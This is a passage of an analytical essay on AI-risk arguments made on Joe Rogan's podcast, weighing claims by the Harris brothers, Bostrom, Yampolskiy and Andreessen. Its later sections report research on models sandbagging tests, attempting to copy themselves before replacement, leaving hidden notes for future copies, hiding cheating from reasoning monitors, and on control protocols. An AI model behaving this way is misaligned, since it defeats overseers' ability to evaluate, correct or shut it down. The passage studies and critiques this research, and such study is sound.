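| 3 | 10²⁴ | A license and strict protection of the model's files | 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ |
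| 4 | 10²⁵ | A ban on training for now | 10²⁷, more likely 10²⁸ |

The example thresholds are very strict. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already a year old, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the thresholds would have barred anyone from training another model like it. He liked the structure but thought such low thresholds would drive AI development abroad, mostly to friendly countries like the UK. Gladstone replied beneath his review that the numbers illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds and that regulators should set their own. He accepted the correction but answered that people would treat any published number as a proposal.

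Commenters on the review pointed out that a fixed limit also becomes weaker over time, because developers learn to get the same results from less computing power. If the amount they need halves every year, after five years the same limit allows models that would originally have needed 32 times as much computing power. Regulators could lower the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary companies. A limit also gives developers another reason to find efficient methods, which makes computing power a poorer measure of danger.

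Gladstone AI measured safety by "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matches the best in existence. In its example, it aimed for at least 18 months to reproduce GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, so that the government would have time to notice and respond. Open-weight models defeat this scheme because anyone who can download a finished model doesn't need to train one, so the plan would bar developers of licensed models from publishing their files.

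The restrictions would hurt people who build on open models, including small companies and university researchers who cannot afford to train their own. Gladstone AI replied to this kind of objection that the catastrophic risks come from very few systems and that most AI work should go ahead freely. This reply is convincing only if the thresholds are high. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and Mowshowitz doubted that publishing GPT-3.5 would do much harm.

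Mowshowitz also thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation, namely that governments usually carry it out badly and that it invites regulatory capture. Andreessen uses the regulatory capture argument against licensing. Mowshowitz still favored rules of this kind because he considered the alternative worse.

### Explaining the danger to Rogan

In #2156 the brothers based much of their case on scaling. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and developers had found that larger models, trained on more text with more computing power, predict better in a fairly regular way. To predict well, a model has to learn a good deal about the world, just as a person needs to know some physics to complete a sentence in a physics textbook. Developers can forecast how much the predictions will improve, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities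 will come with that.

Harris and colleagues cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues, to explain why people would lose control of AI, since better prediction alone does not explain it. Suppose a program can reach one outcome if someone switches it off and 100 outcomes if it stays on. If its preferences are random, there is a 99 percent chance that its favorite outcome is one of the 100, in which case its best plan is to avoid the off switch, even if it has no fear of death. But the result assumes perfect planners with random goals, and training does not choose goals at random. It therefore shows how resistance to shutdown could arise, but not how often it will.

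The argument about weapons is easier to follow because criminals already write malicious software and want it to be better and cheaper. Harris and colleagues cite a 2022 post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected AI to make such software far more harmful within a year or two.

In #2156, the brothers told a story that nobody outside the companies can check. They said that a model of about GPT-4's size, when told to repeat a single word endlessly, might break off and start talking about itself and its suffering. They said insiders called this "rant mode" and that engineers at a leading laboratory had orders to reduce it.

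Part of the story matches published research. In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that when they told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it eventually produced other text, sometimes including passages memorized from its training data. A chatbot's talk about feelings does not prove that it feels anything. The brothers did not name the laboratory, and no company has published an engineering target like the one they described.

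Their written report has the same weakness. It quotes insiders who thought their laboratories were unprepared, and it describes one laboratory that tested improved autonomous agents without any monitoring. Mowshowitz believed much of this, but he pointed out that the alarming quotations came from three people out of about 200, so a skeptic could assume they were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the interviewees agreed with them, which the report could have included without naming anyone.

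Some insiders also estimated the chance that AI would have a catastrophic effect during 2024, and their estimates ranged from 4 to 20 percent. No obvious catastrophe occurred, but this does little to settle who was right, since even the highest estimate left an 80 percent chance that none would.

### The time on the doomsday clock

Rogan opened episode #2311 by asking what time it was on a doomsday clock for AI, where midnight means everyone is finished. This account follows the machine transcript in Speak AI's *#2311*.

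Jeremie cited a measurement by the research group METR, which times how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. He said that for an AI researcher's work, this length had reached an hour and was doubling every four months, so AI would be doing month-long tasks by 2027. His arithmetic is right, since a working month is about 167 hours, which takes between seven and eight doublings, or about two and a half years from April 2025.

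Progress has since been faster than his forecast, which implied tasks of about nine or ten hours by May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. But this is weak evidence of the time on Rogan's clock, because a system that fails half of its tasks needs supervision, and success on software projects does not show whether people can control it.

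Jeremie singled out AI research because a system that can do it could speed up the development of its successors. Masad later called this prospect "the point of takeoff". Edouard compared people in charge of a superintelligence to a toddler in charge of an adult, and Yampolskiy made a similar comparison using squirrels.

Jeremie also expected single data centers to draw more than a gigawatt by 2027, roughly as much electricity as a million homes. This looks about right, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest one in operation at 946 megawatts.

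### China and the laboratories

The brothers had spent the previous year asking what a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would require. That same month, they published a partly redacted report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, and Time summarized its central finding in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. On the show, Jeremie went further, saying that, based on everything the brothers had seen, "there is not a single lab right now that isn't being spied on successfully" by the Chinese.

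Listeners cannot see what the brothers saw, but public evidence supports the weaker claim that AI laboratories are vulnerable. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese firms. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, judged that most leading laboratories were unprepared for the most capable state attackers. This evidence does not show that the laboratories have lost everything. Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that nobody had publicly reported the theft of a leading model's files, which he found strange if security was as bad as the brothers said. Spies may have been waiting until the models were worth more, or keeping quiet about what they had.

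The brothers' argument about hardware rests partly on geography, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Jeremie said that an attacker who got into its network could tamper with the chips' built-in software before they reached an American data center. He also said that China was known to have planted hidden access in parts for the US electrical grid, but he gave no example. Edouard told the true story of a carved wooden seal that Soviet children gave to the American ambassador in 1945. It hung in his office for seven years with a battery-free listening device inside. The story shows how patient a spy agency can be, but it is not evidence about any AI company.

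US export controls banned sales of chipmaking equipment to some Chinese companies but allowed sales to others. Edouard described two neighboring factories, one covered by the ban and one not, with a bridge built between them to pass silicon back and forth. He also said that executives warn officials that further controls would ruin their companies, then tell investors that the controls will hardly matter. Shareholders can sue over a false statement, he said, while officials do nothing. His point about incentives is good, and anyone can check it by comparing a company's lobbying with its earnings calls.

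Other claims were much weaker. Edouard said that emergency phone lines had failed in four states at once and that officials called it an accident too quickly, because blaming a foreign government would have forced them to respond. He was probably referring to April 2024, when the network company Lumen blamed failures in three states on a crew installing a light pole. A company that knows where its cable broke can explain an outage quickly, so the speed of the explanation is not suspicious.

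Jeremie also relayed a story from someone at an intelligence agency about a power cut in Berkeley, California, in about 2019. Chinese students in one dormitory supposedly panicked because they could not make their scheduled reports to Communist Party handlers, who might punish their families. He added that more than a tenth of the staff at top American laboratories were Chinese nationals or had ties to mainland China. Rogan called it "bananas" that Chinese nationals work on AI when they "have to check-in with the CCP".

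Even if the dormitory story is true, it does not show that Chinese researchers in general report to anyone. Jeremie himself said that Chinese people abroad are the main victims of this pressure and have made amazing contributions to American AI. Excluding them would also hurt the US. In 1955 the US deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

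Edouard mentioned a data center security specialist who had read the brothers' report and thought they were talking to the wrong people. She doubted that special forces soldiers knew much about the subject and said they mostly blew things up. The brothers replied that elite units include some of the world's best at getting into protected places. Rogan called her remark "ego", and the three men joked about her lattes and avocado toast. Jeremie then said, more fairly, that each group of experts understands part of the problem and that much of the brothers' work had been to bring the groups together.

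### Why the emphasis changed

China was already part of the brothers' argument in 2024. Harris and colleagues had warned that someone could steal American models and turn them against the US, and export controls were among the first steps they proposed. They wanted to use the time those steps gained to build up oversight of American companies. But in the first hour and a half of #2311, neither brother proposed a licensing agency or a limit on training, and Jeremie said security measures should not be so irritating that they slow progress.

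The brothers attribute the change to new evidence: after finishing the first report, they met soldiers and intelligence specialists who kept showing them new ways into supposedly secure buildings. This would explain why they began to talk more about security, but not why they stopped talking about licenses, since securing a model does nothing to make it controllable. Jeremie still put the chance that people could control a superintelligence at about fifty-fifty.

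The change was not due to a different Rogan audience either, since the brothers were speaking to much the same listeners both times, but their audience in Washington had changed. The investigation into a superintelligence project began while Joe Biden was president, but Jeremie said that over the last six months their focus had shifted to building secure facilities. That period began at about the time of Donald Trump's election. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, and a new licensing agency then had little chance. A firm that advises officials has an obvious reason to propose policies they might accept. Judging by the timing, the most likely explanation is that new evidence led the brothers to add the material on espionage and the new administration led them to drop the licenses.

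### Whether security slows the race

Jeremie described one camp that fears losing control of AI and so wants a deal with China, and another that distrusts China and so persuades itself that controlling AI must be possible. He thought each camp was right about the danger it took seriously but was ignoring the other danger.

He compared an American company that builds better models without protecting them to a motorboat towing a water-skier. The driver keeps accelerating because the skier is right behind him. If Chinese spies can copy every advance, going faster gives the US no lead, so accelerationists who want to beat China should want better security first. Jeremie said the US could use the time gained from a secure lead to avoid "that final leap" to superintelligence.

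But a country with a lead need not use it to be careful. Companies would still be competing with each other, and officials who had paid for a Manhattan Project would expect results. China could tell from the name alone that the US intends to build AGI first. In 2024 Harris and colleagues had themselves warned that competition between countries could set off an arms race over AGI.

The brothers also wanted the US to be able to damage Chinese AI projects. Edouard's model was Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed that everything was normal. Rogan objected that China would do the same to the US. Jeremie agreed that an equal ability to sabotage each other might deter both sides, an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). But he said China could currently do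 far more damage because it makes so much of America's equipment.

The brothers' two arguments about sabotage conflict. They said that rivals behave only when they expect consequences, and compared them to a child who has to return a stolen toy. Yet Edouard admired Stuxnet because its victims could not tell they were being attacked. Secret sabotage may delay a project, but it cannot deter a government that blames its own engineers for the failures. Open sabotage can deter, but it invites retaliation against American data centers, which the brothers consider easy targets.

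### The proposals by 2026

Federal policy addressed the brothers' concern about China but did not adopt their licensing system. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Harris and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite for American developers. By October 2026, Congress had not created a licensing agency.

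The same plan called for wider export controls and stricter enforcement to deny China advanced computing power, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). But the administration also withdrew Biden's worldwide rules on access to AI chips and set out to sell American AI abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a security think tank. Officials hoped that countries with American systems would not come to depend on Chinese ones.

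In 2026 the US government briefly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first time it had used such controls to keep foreigners from using frontier AI, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it shut off the affected models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a small group of vetted users use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

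Harris and colleagues had wanted similar emergency powers, but under published rules and with a right for companies to sue for their losses if an order proved unjustified. The 2026 controls came from export law, which is meant to keep technology from foreigners and gives the government no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans.

Jeremie had told Rogan that a deal with China was a nonstarter. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They did not agree to any limits on what either country may build.

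## Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy on controlling superintelligence

Jeremie Harris gave people about an even chance of controlling a superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent about two decades at Oxford, also thinks control may be possible, but in recent years he has put more weight on what people lose by waiting to build it. Roman Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible. Bostrom and Yampolskiy both take seriously the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and Rogan argued with each of them about it.

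### The simulation argument

Bostrom first came on the show in September 2019, in episode #1350. According to the timestamps in StrikeEngine's *Joe Rogan vs Nick Bostrum*, a viewer's account, the argument about simulation began an hour and 56 minutes in and was still going at two hours and 27 minutes, near the end. That left almost two hours beforehand for AI risk and other topics.

Bostrom published the argument in 2003. He imagines a civilization with enough computing power to simulate its own ancestors in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. If it ran many of these simulations, simulated people would outnumber those who lived in the original history. The fraction of people who are simulated is:

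f = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1)

Here p is the share of civilizations that survive long enough to be able to run such simulations, i is the share of those that choose to, and N is the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are p × i × N simulated ones, and the 1 represents the original. The number of people per history cancels out if it is about the same in all of them. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki later repaired the argument for cases where it differs.

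Suppose one civilization in 100 survives (p), one in 10 of the survivors runs simulations (i), and each of those runs 10,000 (N). Then p × i × N is 10, and 10 out of every 11 people, or 91 percent, are simulated. If only one survivor in 100,000 runs simulations, the product is 0.001 and about 0.1 percent of people are simulated. Bostrom expects N to be enormous, so the share is close to 100 percent unless p or i is tiny. He concludes that almost no civilizations survive, or almost none of the survivors run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* he adds that the argument doesn't establish which of these is true, and that he assigns only a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation.

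Rogan would not accept that if most people are simulated, he probably is too. He thought people might one day build such a simulation but saw no reason to think that anyone had built one yet. Bostrom explained the inference to the podcaster Lex Fridman the following year, in AI Podcast Clips' *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation*. If two groups of people have the same kinds of experiences, and you can't tell from your own experience which group you belong to, your probability of being in each should match its share of the total. He calls this the "bland principle of indifference". In support, he argued that if everyone is simulated, you can be certain that you are too. If 99.9 percent are simulated, you should be nearly certain, because a single unsimulated person somewhere should not change the answer much.

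Rogan was right that there must be a time before the first simulation. But a simulated Rogan in a simulated 2019 would also see primitive virtual reality and conclude that nobody had built a realistic simulation yet. Rogan could have avoided the conclusion that we are probably simulated by denying that simulated people would be conscious, or by expecting civilizations to run very few simulations. He could also have said that if we are simulated, what we know about computers comes from inside the simulation and may not apply outside it.

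Rogan made the same objection to Yampolskiy in July 2025, and Yampolskiy gave much the same answer as Bostrom. Yampolskiy also offered to commit to running a billion simulations of their interview in the future, so that Rogan would probably be in one of them. The promise adds little, since it matters only if Yampolskiy can keep it.

### Bostrom's change of emphasis

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a best-seller despite being dense, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted. In it he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could pursue something worthless, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well to avoid being corrected, then stops once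 it is strong enough that people can't correct it.

In 2019, the year of his first Rogan interview, Nick Bostrom still mainly theorized about disasters. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published that year, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilization by default. He considered surveillance of everyone on Earth as one possible protection.

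When Bostrom returned on July 14, 2026 (#2525), he still described serious dangers, but much of the conversation was about what people might do if things went well. According to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), he said that following AI had become nearly a full-time job and that the computing power behind it was growing by about 240 percent a year. At that rate, it would increase almost 40-fold in three years. Both men thought superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that AI systems might then design ever better successors, which Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion.

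Bostrom separated the technical problem of alignment from the political problem of choosing whose values AI should serve. Yampolskiy had suggested to Rogan that giving each person a private virtual universe would partly solve the political problem, because eight billion people would not have to agree on values. But someone would still have to control the superintelligence running those universes, so the proposal works only if the technical problem is solved.

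Bostrom suggested a brief slowdown just before superintelligence so researchers could study nearly finished systems, which should teach them more than a longer pause with weaker ones. But the slowdown would come when a lead was most valuable and companies least wanted to stop. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, they might also notice the right moment too late. Bostrom doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible.

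He also considered the harm of delay, noting that some 65 million people die each year. That is roughly the number of deaths from all causes, though Shortform attributes them to preventable ones. Bostrom includes them all because he thinks superintelligence could cure aging. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper from earlier in 2026, he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If someone can expect to live another 40 years without it and another 1,000 if it goes well, building it raises their remaining life expectancy to 100 years, even with a 90 percent chance that it kills them immediately.

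This calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom left future generations out of the 2026 paper to see what followed for existing people, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had argued that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Whether his new argument justifies speed therefore depends mostly on how much future generations count. The surgery comparison has another weakness, because a patient agrees to an operation, while a few companies would be taking this risk for everyone.

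Bostrom told Rogan that human awareness is like a janitor's closet in a cathedral, and that a mind powered by an entire star might surpass ours by more than ours surpasses an insect's. Rogan uses similar comparisons to suggest that machines will replace people. Bostrom was also interested in what people could become by living longer, improving their memories or moving their minds into computers. All of this assumes that a larger machine mind would have richer experiences, and nobody knows whether it would.

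Bostrom called having to sell a third of one's waking day to live "slavery lite", and said schools prepare children for it like a conveyor belt. If machines did all the necessary work, he expected people to turn to friendship, art, spirituality and games with invented goals. He compared them to British aristocrats, who spent their free time cultivating talents and friendships. But the aristocrats owned their land, while people without jobs might depend on payments that a government or company could stop. Yampolskiy was gloomier and told Rogan that people discuss a basic income but never "unconditional basic meaning".

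### Why Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible

Yampolskiy completed his doctorate in 2008 and worked on keeping automated players out of online casinos. Around 2012 he set out to make superintelligence safe. He told Rogan that each part of the problem turned out to be unsolvable and contained further unsolvable problems, "like a fractal", according to Speak's machine transcript.

Yampolskiy's full case that superintelligence cannot be controlled appears in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and several earlier papers. He argues that to control a system, people have to understand its decisions, predict what it will do and verify that it is safe. A complete explanation of a superintelligence's decision would be too complicated for people to follow, and a simplified one would leave out things that might matter. People could not predict all its decisions, since anyone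 who could predict every move of a better chess player would play just as well. And whatever people used to verify it would itself need verifying, and so on without end.

He adds a logical puzzle about a machine that obeys every order. If someone orders it to disobey, any response would both obey and disobey the order. No machine can therefore obey every possible order, but a machine doesn't need to do that to be useful. It could refuse such an order and still shut down when told to.

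The other arguments have similar limits. Someone who cannot predict a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Likewise, people might not need to predict a superintelligence's next action if they can establish that it will not do certain things. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can answer every interesting question about every program's behavior, but they can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

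Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro build on this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which proposes that AI should write programs together with proofs that the programs are safe. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but a short, simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. This is a good answer to the endless chain of verifiers, but it works only if people can define "safe" mathematically, and nobody has done that for harm to humanity. The proof would also have to cover how a program affects people and the physical world, which is far harder than proving something about code.

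Other researchers try to limit the harm an untrusted system can do. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues treated GPT-4 as if it might deliberately hide flaws in the code it wrote. A weaker model that they trusted marked the most suspicious code for people to inspect. These methods caught a good deal of sabotage, but they depend on the weaker model recognizing it. They may work for the next few generations of AI and still fail against a system thousands of times smarter than its overseers, which is the case Yampolskiy cares about.

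Yampolskiy told Rogan that nobody had published a refutation of his work and that critics should prove him wrong. But without a proof either way, whether superintelligence can be controlled is an open question. He also called for slowing AI down until someone finds a safety mechanism, and for prizes to encourage the search. If control is impossible, nobody will find such a mechanism, and he should want a permanent ban on superintelligence. The prizes make more sense, since they would test his claim.

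### One failure, forever

Yampolskiy told Rogan that perfect safety is impossible for software, but that superintelligence requires it because there is no second chance. If a system makes one mistake in a billion decisions and makes a billion decisions a minute, he said, "in ten minutes, you are screwed." Such a system would average one mistake a minute, but his conclusion follows only if any mistake can be fatal. When OpenAI's models escaped a security test in July 2026 and hacked a start-up, the failure was serious, but people survived it. Yampolskiy could reply that those models were not superintelligent.

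His argument is more convincing when applied only to fatal failures. If the chance of a fatal failure is q each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of fatal failure each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Practically certain |

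A risk of 1 percent a year makes disaster more likely than not over a century. The total risk depends heavily on the period, as the table also shows. To reach the 99.9 percent that Rogan attributed to Yampolskiy, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7 percent over a century, but only about 0.07 percent over 10,000 years. Someone who thinks AI is quite safe in any given year could therefore agree with Yampolskiy's figure if the period is long enough.

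Disaster is not certain, even over unlimited time, if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade. The chance that a fatal failure ever happens is then about 18 percent. Aviation has become much safer as engineers learned from crashes, and AI might become safer in the same way.

Yampolskiy expects otherwise because engineers cannot learn from a crash that kills everyone, and because the system they are trying to control will keep changing. He told Rogan that superintelligence would build a better version of itself, which would build another, so a safety mechanism would have to work for all of them. He also said that more money and computing power reliably make AI more capable, while nobody can turn a billion dollars into "billion dollars worth of safety". The risk could rise over time if each generation is harder to control than the last,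 or fall if a safe superintelligence helped people build a safe successor. Yampolskiy agreed that one friendly AI could help make another, but called it a catch-22 because people would need the first one to get started.

He also expected advanced AI to discard whatever values people gave it. He said game-playing systems first learned from people and then got better by starting from scratch, and he thought AI would do the same with general knowledge. But AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go without studying human games, did without human strategies and still had the goal of winning. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a capable AI would protect its goals because it could not achieve its current goals if it replaced them. In his view, the danger is that people give an AI the wrong goals and then cannot correct them.

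Yampolskiy relied on comparisons with animals for much of the rest of his argument. Besides the squirrels, he pointed out that people building a house will destroy an ant colony without hating ants. But squirrels did not design, train or test people before releasing them, as developers can with AI. A defender of the comparison could reply that evolution shaped people to have children, yet many use contraception. That is a better reason to doubt that training gives a machine the goals its makers wanted, but it does not show how often training will fail.

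### Whether models hide their abilities

Yampolskiy told Rogan that "we would not know" if an AI were hiding its abilities. Hiding them would resemble Bostrom's treacherous turn. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave models multiplication problems and access to a document saying that developers would remove their mathematical ability if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when it had a reason to do well and 34 percent when it had a reason to do badly. So a model can hide an ability without anyone telling it to. But the researchers created the incentive and put the document where the model would find it, so the result does not show how often models do this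 in ordinary use.

Rogan's story about a version of ChatGPT that copied itself and left messages for its future self seems to combine two reports. In another of Apollo's tests, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to copy what it took to be its own files after reading that it would be replaced. The files were fake, and researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of that model that left hidden notes for future copies of itself during Apollo's tests.

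Training can reduce this behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to read and apply rules against deception. This reduced the share of test runs in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also detected more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that detecting a test itself improved its behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't detect a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

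Yampolskiy's claim that we would not know goes too far for the models in these experiments, because they often wrote out their reasoning and researchers could read their plans. Researchers may not always be able to do this. In 2025, an OpenAI team led by Bowen Baker found that a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the question more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues. One team trained some models to sandbag, or hide their abilities, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The most effective method was to train a suspect model briefly on a correct answer, after which the sandbagging models performed at full strength. But this training also improved some honest models, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.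 The experiment supports Yampolskiy's worry about detection, but it does not show that any released model is much smarter than it appears.

### Losing judgment through dependence

AI could also take control without hiding anything. Yampolskiy said he could no longer find his way home without GPS. He said that as people leave more decisions to AI, they lose practice and become a "biological bottleneck" that slows the machines down. Owners would then have a good reason to leave people out of decisions, even if no AI had ever resisted an order.

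Rogan said a recent study had found reduced cognitive function in regular ChatGPT users. He probably meant *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions while writing, and they remembered less of their essays. The study measured how hard people's brains worked on one kind of task and did not establish a general decline in cognitive function.

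Better evidence comes from a study of Polish doctors who used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22 percent when they worked without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed. But the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months, which makes Yampolskiy's account of dependence easier to believe than his impossibility argument.

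### What other people estimate

Yampolskiy exaggerated when he told Rogan that AI leaders have all said AI will kill everyone and that expert surveys give a 30 percent p(doom). In 2023, Sam Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not predict extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did give a 25 percent chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly".

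The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The averages were higher, at 14 to 19 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Yampolskiy's 30 percent is well above all of these, but even a 5 percent chance of extinction is far greater than people accept from any other industry.

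Yampolskiy also said that winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, support the 30 percent figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both, estimated in 2024 that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has put the risk below 0.01 percent. Hinton and LeCun know the technology equally well, so their disagreement must come largely from different expectations about future systems.

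Severin Field examined that disagreement in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown. Many may therefore have accepted or rejected the case for danger without knowing one of its main arguments.

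## Investors and company heads who argue against slowing down

Severin Field found that experts tend to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Marc Andreessen has defended the first view on Rogan's show since July 2023. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. Strict rules on AI could cost him a lot of money. His firm has backed Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the chatbot company Character.AI, according to TechCrunch (2024), and he sits on Meta's board, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

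### Software without desires

Andreessen (2023) made his case against slowing down in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words published that June. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

In the essay, he describes AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other technology. He argues that AI won't want to kill anyone because it didn't evolve a drive to survive and compete, as animals did, and because it isn't alive and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

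This is a good answer to films in which a machine wakes up and hates its makers, but not to Bostrom or Yampolskiy, whose arguments don't depend on machines having feelings. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without any desire to, because it selects moves that lead to a win. The danger comes from a system that steers toward an outcome nobody intended and is good at getting past obstacles, including people. A toaster can't plan, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately failed arithmetic problems after reading that it would lose its abilities if it scored high. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply by a private equity investor who is just as excited about AI's benefits, calls Andreessen's understanding of the risks "quite basic".

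Andreessen also asked what observation would prove the pessimists wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. That was a fair challenge in 2023, when most of the case was theoretical. Researchers have since tested whether models deceive, sabotage and resist replacement. The results have been mixed, so the tests could have come out either way. But Andreessen did not say what result would persuade him that AI is dangerous.

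He did concede one risk, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he answered that their acts are mostly illegal already and that defenders should use AI too. This answer works better for fraud than for a biological weapon, since prosecutors can act only after an attack and a vaccine takes months.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen used an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain why people were alarmed about AI. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined lives, while bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. Andreessen compared sincere believers in AI danger to the Baptists. He compared people who exploit the panic to the bootleggers, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. This second group includes large technology companies that promote doomsday views because they stand to make more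 money, according to Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023).

The comparison explains how a bad law can win support, but it can't show that a given law is bad. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from rules requiring them, but fires are still dangerous. The comparison also leaves out people who profit when there are no rules, such as an investor in AI start-ups.

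Andreessen wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, with no restrictions on open-weight models and no government protection from competition. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win. In the July 2023 episode, he told Rogan that officials in Washington began their conversations with him hating technology companies and wanting to damage them, but wanted American AI to succeed once he mentioned China. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him saying that China's leaders see AI as a means of "population control" and sell surveillance systems to other governments.

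Andreessen does fear AI when a government controls it. Sixteen months later, he told Rogan that the American government was the threat.

### The meetings in Washington

In episode #2234, on November 26, 2024, three weeks after Trump's election, Andreessen described meetings with Biden officials that spring as the most alarming he had ever attended. He said the officials planned "full government control" of a small number of large AI companies and told him not to bother starting new ones, according to the excerpt in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. He said there would be two or three companies and that officials considered the matter settled. When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You endorse Donald Trump," according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting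 last spring*.

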